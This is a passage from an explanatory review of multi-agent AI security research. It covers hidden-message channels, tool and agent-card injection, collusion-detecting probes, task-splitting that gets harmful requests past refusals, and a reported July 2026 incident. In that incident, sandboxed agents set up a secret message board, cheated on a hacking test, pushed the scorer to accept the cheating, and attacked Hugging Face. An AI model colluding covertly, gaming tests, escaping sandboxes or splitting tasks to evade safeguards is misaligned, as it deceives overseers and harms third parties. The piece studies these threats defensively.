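| **Total out of 50** | **15** | **4** | **3** |

The fall from 15 to 4 or 3 depends heavily on one game, Painter. Without it, the totals are 8, 4 and 2 out of 40, and chance could explain differences of that size. Complete failures are stronger evidence, because even without Painter they rose from 14 to 24 out of 40 in both paraphrasing conditions. Rewording therefore disrupted the hidden channels but did not close all of them.

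Other defences in the agenda reduce agents' usefulness much less. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) built three filters for AI travel planners. The first turns free-form requests into a fixed format, the second withholds personal details that the task does not need, and the third checks each action against learned rules. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and the agenda reports no loss of usefulness. But booking a trip fits a fixed format far better than writing software does. According to the agenda, free-form communication is essential to making AI agents useful across many tasks, so the trade-off between security and usefulness may be worst for the agents that people most want.

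### The research programme

The research programme begins with environment design, which limits what agents can do even if no one detects an attack. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), is the agenda's most developed example. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but cannot use tools. A separate interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each action. If a malicious email tries to change the recipient of a payment, the interpreter can block the change.

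CaMeL stopped nearly all such attacks on a standard test and performed comparably on ordinary tasks. It works less well when the next step depends on the content of the untrusted material, and no one has yet shown how to secure a whole network of agents this way.

A second line of work concerns provenance, meaning where data came from and who changed it. A digital signature can prove who sent a message and that no one altered it, but not that it is true. Agents also summarise and combine what they receive, which makes the origin of the data harder to trace. Schroeder de Witt and his coauthors want data to carry labels indicating how far later agents should trust it.

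Provenance matters most on the agentic web, an internet where agents deal directly with one another. Two protocols already support the agentic web. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate work. Attackers can exploit both. An MCP tool can carry malicious instructions in its description, or its owner can change what the tool does after gaining an agent's trust. In A2A, agents introduce themselves with "agent cards", which can also contain malicious instructions, and other agents tend to trust these cards. Neither protocol has a built-in way to enforce limits on agents' actions or to detect collusion.

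Monitoring is harder with agents such as OpenClaw, which act when an event or timer triggers them and keep a lasting memory. An attacker can plant an instruction that stays dormant until a condition is met, so a monitor that reads only messages may never detect it. The authors want monitors to cover memory, triggers and internal activity as well as messages, an approach that Schroeder de Witt's lab has since tested. They also want better benchmarks, because current ones often don't show whether a team succeeded through coordination or because one model was good enough on its own. The StarCraft benchmark from his early career had a similar weakness.

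For containment, the agenda recommends isolating sensitive components, checking every request between agents, and cutting connections after an alarm. According to the agenda, none of these measures guarantees protection against hidden messages.

Attribution, the last part of the programme, draws on long-standing research on how to divide credit for a shared reward among cooperating agents. One method, the Shapley value, adds the agents to a group in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. In the database example, the leak needs both the reader and the emailer. If there is also a third agent that does nothing, the reader and the emailer each complete the pair in half of the orders, so each receives half the blame and the third agent receives none. But the calculation cannot show whether the emailer was malicious or had been tricked. It also requires reliable records,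 which a malicious agent may falsify.

### Who is responsible for a group of agents?

The 2026 version argues that these problems also undermine the usual methods of regulation. Regulators certify individual models, and courts look for a defective product or a responsible party. Neither approach works well if the database reader and the emailer belong to different companies and both work as designed.

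The authors examine governance at three levels. At the institutional level, they note that the EU AI Act does not mention multi-agent risks. Singapore's framework of January 2026 does, but it is voluntary. The middle level is protocols, which could require agents to identify themselves and keep records. The lowest level is controls that operate while agents run.

For that level, the agenda relies mainly on *Institutional AI* (2026), by Syrnikov and colleagues. In a simulated market, language-model agents settled on collusive prices, and prompts telling them not to collude had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when the researchers added a public set of permitted actions and penalties, and software to enforce it. The agenda concludes that written prohibitions do not bind agents under pressure to optimise. One simulated market is too little evidence for such a general conclusion, but the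 result is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone.

Getting companies to adopt such controls is also a problem, because a company that monitors its agents pays the full cost while others get most of the benefit. Adoption by the largest companies alone may not be enough, since one badly secured tool can compromise every agent that connects to it.

### How new and how real are the threats?

Other security frameworks already cover part of multi-agent security. MAESTRO, a 2025 method for finding threats to AI agents, includes interactions between agents as one of its layers. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, has a guide to threats in multi-agent systems. Slides by Sotiropoulos list an Agentic Security Initiative among OWASP's projects and include multi-agent systems as a stage in the development of agents.

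In 2025, Schroeder de Witt acknowledged overlap with known threats but wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had presented these combinations in a coherent framework. The 2026 version adds that existing threat models handle conversations well but miss attacks triggered by a later event. The first claim is modest and fair. The second cites OWASP guidance from 2023, so it does not address OWASP's newer work on agents. The agenda's more distinctive contribution is its emphasis on attacks that no monitor can detect.

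The categories also overlap. "Cascade attacks" is a threat class and "cascading" is a dimension, and the dimension of detectability overlaps with stealth, which is a cross-cutting problem. The dimensions are described as independent of the threat classes, but a cascade attack scores highly on cascading by definition. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, but it would be a problem for anyone counting incidents by type.

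A more serious objection is that many of the threats had not occurred outside experiments. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "the majority of these risks have not yet emerged". The agenda often relies on older events instead, such as the flash crash of 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Its treatment of the crash is inconsistent: one passage presents it as proof that trading algorithms can trigger a collapse, but a case study in the same document cites later research which found that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

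Hammond and colleagues reply that large numbers of interacting agents will soon be normal, so researchers should prepare before harm occurs. This is a good reason to study the threats and adopt easy protections early, but a weaker reason to accept burdensome ones, such as rewording every message.

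## Experiments with trainees on groups of AI agents, and a real incident

One of the experiments below, the study on system architecture, has a clear link to MATS, the programme where Schroeder de Witt mentors people new to AI safety research. Its first two authors, Ben Hagag and William Anderson, list both MATS and the Oxford Witt Lab as affiliations. Junior researchers in his lab led the work on detecting collusion. According to the University of Oxford, its joint first authors are Aaron Rose, who was a third-year engineering undergraduate, and Carissa Cullen, a doctoral student.

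### False memories as a vaccine

Pierre Peigné, Mikolaj Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied the drawbacks of protecting a group of agents in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. Schroeder de Witt was the sixth of seven authors. They simulated a laboratory run by seven AI agents, one of which an attacker controlled. The attacker used it to send the others malicious instructions, which could spread from agent to agent.

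One defence worked like a vaccine. The researchers gave the agents false memories of receiving bad instructions and refusing them. They tested two versions of this defence, as well as general safety instructions.

The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions, but they also tended to make the agents worse at collaborating. This loss is the "tax" in the title. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the tax more broadly, as a trade-off in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce both harm and performance. This experiment alone is not enough to support such a general rule.

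### How the design of a system affects misuse

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked whether it matters how agents are organised when a user makes a harmful request. Schroeder de Witt was third of the four authors, and the paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

The researchers took three existing tests of whether a single agent will carry out harmful requests. One test involves using a web browser, another writing code, and the third operating a desktop computer. They kept the requests the same and varied the system in three ways:

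- **Roles.** One agent does everything, or a coordinator plans the work and passes it to others. Those others may be specialists with only some of the tools, such as an agent that can only click.
- **Connections.** In a star, all messages go through the coordinator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, agents talk directly to each other and no one is in charge.
- **Memory.** Agents see only their own notes, or also their own past reasoning, or everything that every agent has done.

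This gave 13 designs, including the single agent. The table shows selected results for GPT-4o, the study's main model. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the system completed, and "ordinary" is the percentage of legitimate tasks it completed.

| Design | Browser: harmful | Browser: ordinary | Code: harmful | Code: ordinary | Desktop: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
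| Coordinator and one executor | 5.0 | 83.3 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 95.2 | 25.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 | 13.6 |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0 | 97.6 | 15.0 | 62.0 | 18.2 |

In the full GPT-4o results, the multi-agent design completed more harmful requests than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons. But no design was safest in every setting. In the browser setting, the star with four specialists was the most dangerous of the three ways to connect the agents, but it was the least dangerous in the other two settings.

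Hagag and colleagues suggest that the main factor is how much of the request each agent sees. A specialist in a star may receive only a harmless-looking instruction to fill in a form. In the browser mesh, every agent sees the whole goal and can refuse it. The coding chain ran from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. GPT-4o refused 84.4% of harmful coding requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 8.1% in the chain. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this factor from other differences between the settings.

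The evidence about memory is much weaker. In the desktop mesh, harmful completions rose with each increase in shared information, from six of 44 requests (13.6%) to seven (15.9%) and then eight (18.2%). These increases and the changes in the coding test were small enough that chance could explain them.

The paper also says that specialist systems in the browser became "simultaneously more capable and more vulnerable". They became much more vulnerable, but completed only one or two more of the 42 ordinary tasks. In the coding test, specialists were less capable and more vulnerable. The sounder conclusion is that a good score on ordinary tasks is not evidence that a system resists misuse.

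The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser requests in any of the role designs, and none in the coding test. Two open models did much worse. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40% in the browser, and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. Better safety training may therefore solve much of this problem, at least for requests this simple. The tests left out monitors and other dedicated defences, which real systems often have.

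Attackers have already used the same weakness. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave those pieces to other Claude agents. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation and appears to be the coauthor of the architecture study, so his analysis is not independent of Schroeder de Witt's work.

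The practical advice for anyone building such a system is to test the whole system in the setting where it will run. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model and the agents' roles. Hagag, Anderson, Srija Chakraborty and Schroeder de Witt have since published *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for running such tests.

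### Looking for collusion inside the models

If agents can hide their messages, a monitor might do better to examine the agents' internal activity. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with activation probes in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a project Schroeder de Witt supervised. The paper lists him and his Witt Lab at University College London, which is consistent with the visiting title Oxford gave him in September.

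As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers instead of the model's words. The method has three steps:

1. Groups of four agents discuss a decision, such as which patient should receive a liver transplant. In some runs, two of the four have secret instructions to push for the worse option. The researchers record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages.
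2. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the direction in the activations that best separates colluding agents from honest ones. An agent's score is how far its activations point in that direction.
3. A formula combines the agents' scores into one number for the group, and a high number raises an alarm.

The paper compares five ways to do the last step. Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.1. "Peak suspicion" takes the highest score, 2.0, and should work well when one agent stands out. "Deception split" subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 1.8, and should work well when two agents stand out together. Another method, "activation alignment", doesn't use the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other. The authors know of no method that is best in every case, and they doubt that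 one exists.

The most striking results come from a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and uses casual table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two agree on a new code before each game. In one code, a question means sit out, a plain statement means bet a medium amount, and an enthusiastic remark means bet a large amount. The researchers trained the probes only on committee discussions, then tested them on 20 blackjack games with collusion and 20 without. The table gives the AUROC, a detector score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation.

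| Method | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Deception split | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Sorted concatenation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Activation alignment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The paper's headline figure, 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, is for the method that worked best on each one. An operator would have to choose a method before knowing which one works, and a badly chosen method would have done no better than guessing on GPT-OSS.

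The probes did less well in six other kinds of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, where the best method for each model averaged between 0.72 and 0.93. On Llama, the best detector caught only 38% of colluding groups when the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of honest ones. If one group in a thousand colludes, such a detector would catch 38 of the 100 colluding groups among 100,000 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That may be good enough to choose which records a person should read, but not to shut agents down automatically.

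### Could a monitor have read the table talk?

Rose and colleagues also asked language models to find the card counters by reading the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5, with no hint about what to look for, flagged all 40 games, including the 20 honest ones. Better instructions changed its results a great deal.

| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
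| No information about the threat | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| The description and examples with other codes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Examples from the committee discussions | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes also learned from the committees, and the probes clearly did better. But the third row shows that a reader who knew what kind of trick to expect could find the messages, so they were not hidden in the strong sense of perfectly secure steganography.

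A casino could also have monitored the bets. The partner's bets rose and fell with the card count, with an average correlation of 0.42, while the honest players' bets had almost no correlation with it. Anwar and colleagues proposed looking for this kind of visible consequence.

### Do the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

In nearly all these tests, the researchers had told the colluding agents to collude. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the secret instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

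A probe trained as Rose and colleagues describe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its examples of honest agents, and it separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the score fell to 0.61. The probe had relied mostly on the instruction, or on the note that told refusers to decline.

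Rose and colleagues had kept the instruction out of the final prompt and confirmed that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. Neither check answers the objection, because the instruction remained in the colluders' system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before everything else, and no honest agent had a similar instruction. The same was true in blackjack, where the card counters' system prompts told them they belonged to a secret team. Mohsin and Rahman did not test the blackjack game, but its near-perfect scores may have the same cause.

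The activations do seem to contain information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe still scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers after they removed the instruction, and it caught 45% of attempts with 1% false alarms. They also trained a model to have a collusive goal that no prompt mentioned, and the probe that had relied on instructions scored 0.995 at picking out the altered agents. That probe may have detected some other trace of the training, but the result is encouraging for companies worried about hidden goals.

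A probe that mainly detects instructions would still be useful if an attacker had secretly given an agent new orders, but it is less useful against collusion that nobody ordered. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on pairs of agents that approved each other's work without being able to check it properly. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. It is unclear whether those agents were colluding or showing poor judgement.

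Any such monitor needs access to the model's internal activity. Developers have this access for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open model. A company that rents a closed model over the internet would depend on the provider to run the probes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents coordinated without permission during a test that wasn't designed to study collusion. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had put each one in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the others. The agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal system. They used it to cheat on the test, and many attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

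The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board. Citing the investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating.

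OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The public does not use AI agents under these conditions.

### Which warnings came true?

The incident fits Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' definition of multi-agent security, which includes threats that agents amplify by acting on a shared environment. Agents used attack methods that others had posted, so some probably succeeded where they would have failed alone. At least one justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. The agenda and the earlier report by Hammond and colleagues had both warned of groups of agents that begin to act against their operators' wishes.

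The incident is a poorer example of the claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The individual agents were not safe to begin with, and the group seems to have made them worse.

The number of attackers also can't tell us how much the communication mattered, because copies of the same model often behave alike without any contact. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started a project at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. Some of the 700 might have attacked Hugging Face without any encouragement. But the agents did not all behave the same way. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation* describes one that judged another agent's actions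 malicious and refused to take part.

The incident offers little support for Schroeder de Witt's most distinctive warning, about messages that no monitor can detect. The agents put their messages somewhere unexpected, but investigators could read them afterwards, along with the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Ordinary monitoring might have exposed the messages early.

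His practical advice to limit what agents can do holds up better. Properly separated sandboxes would have prevented the agents from using this board, whether they wrote in plain English or in a perfect code. But security engineers have known since the 1970s that isolated programs can leak information through shared systems, so this lesson did not require a new field.

Closing one channel may not stop agents from coordinating when they have to share a market or a workplace. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to send messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so there were no secret messages for a monitor to find.

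Rose and colleagues also tested whether activation probes could detect behaviour like that in the July incident. They built a small imitation of it in which agents could find a request for help on a shared board and post a solution. Across 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The best probe method scored 0.74, and two others were close to chance. These scores are very weak evidence of whether probes would have caught the real agents, because there were so few examples and the probes were trained on a different model from the one they were tested on.
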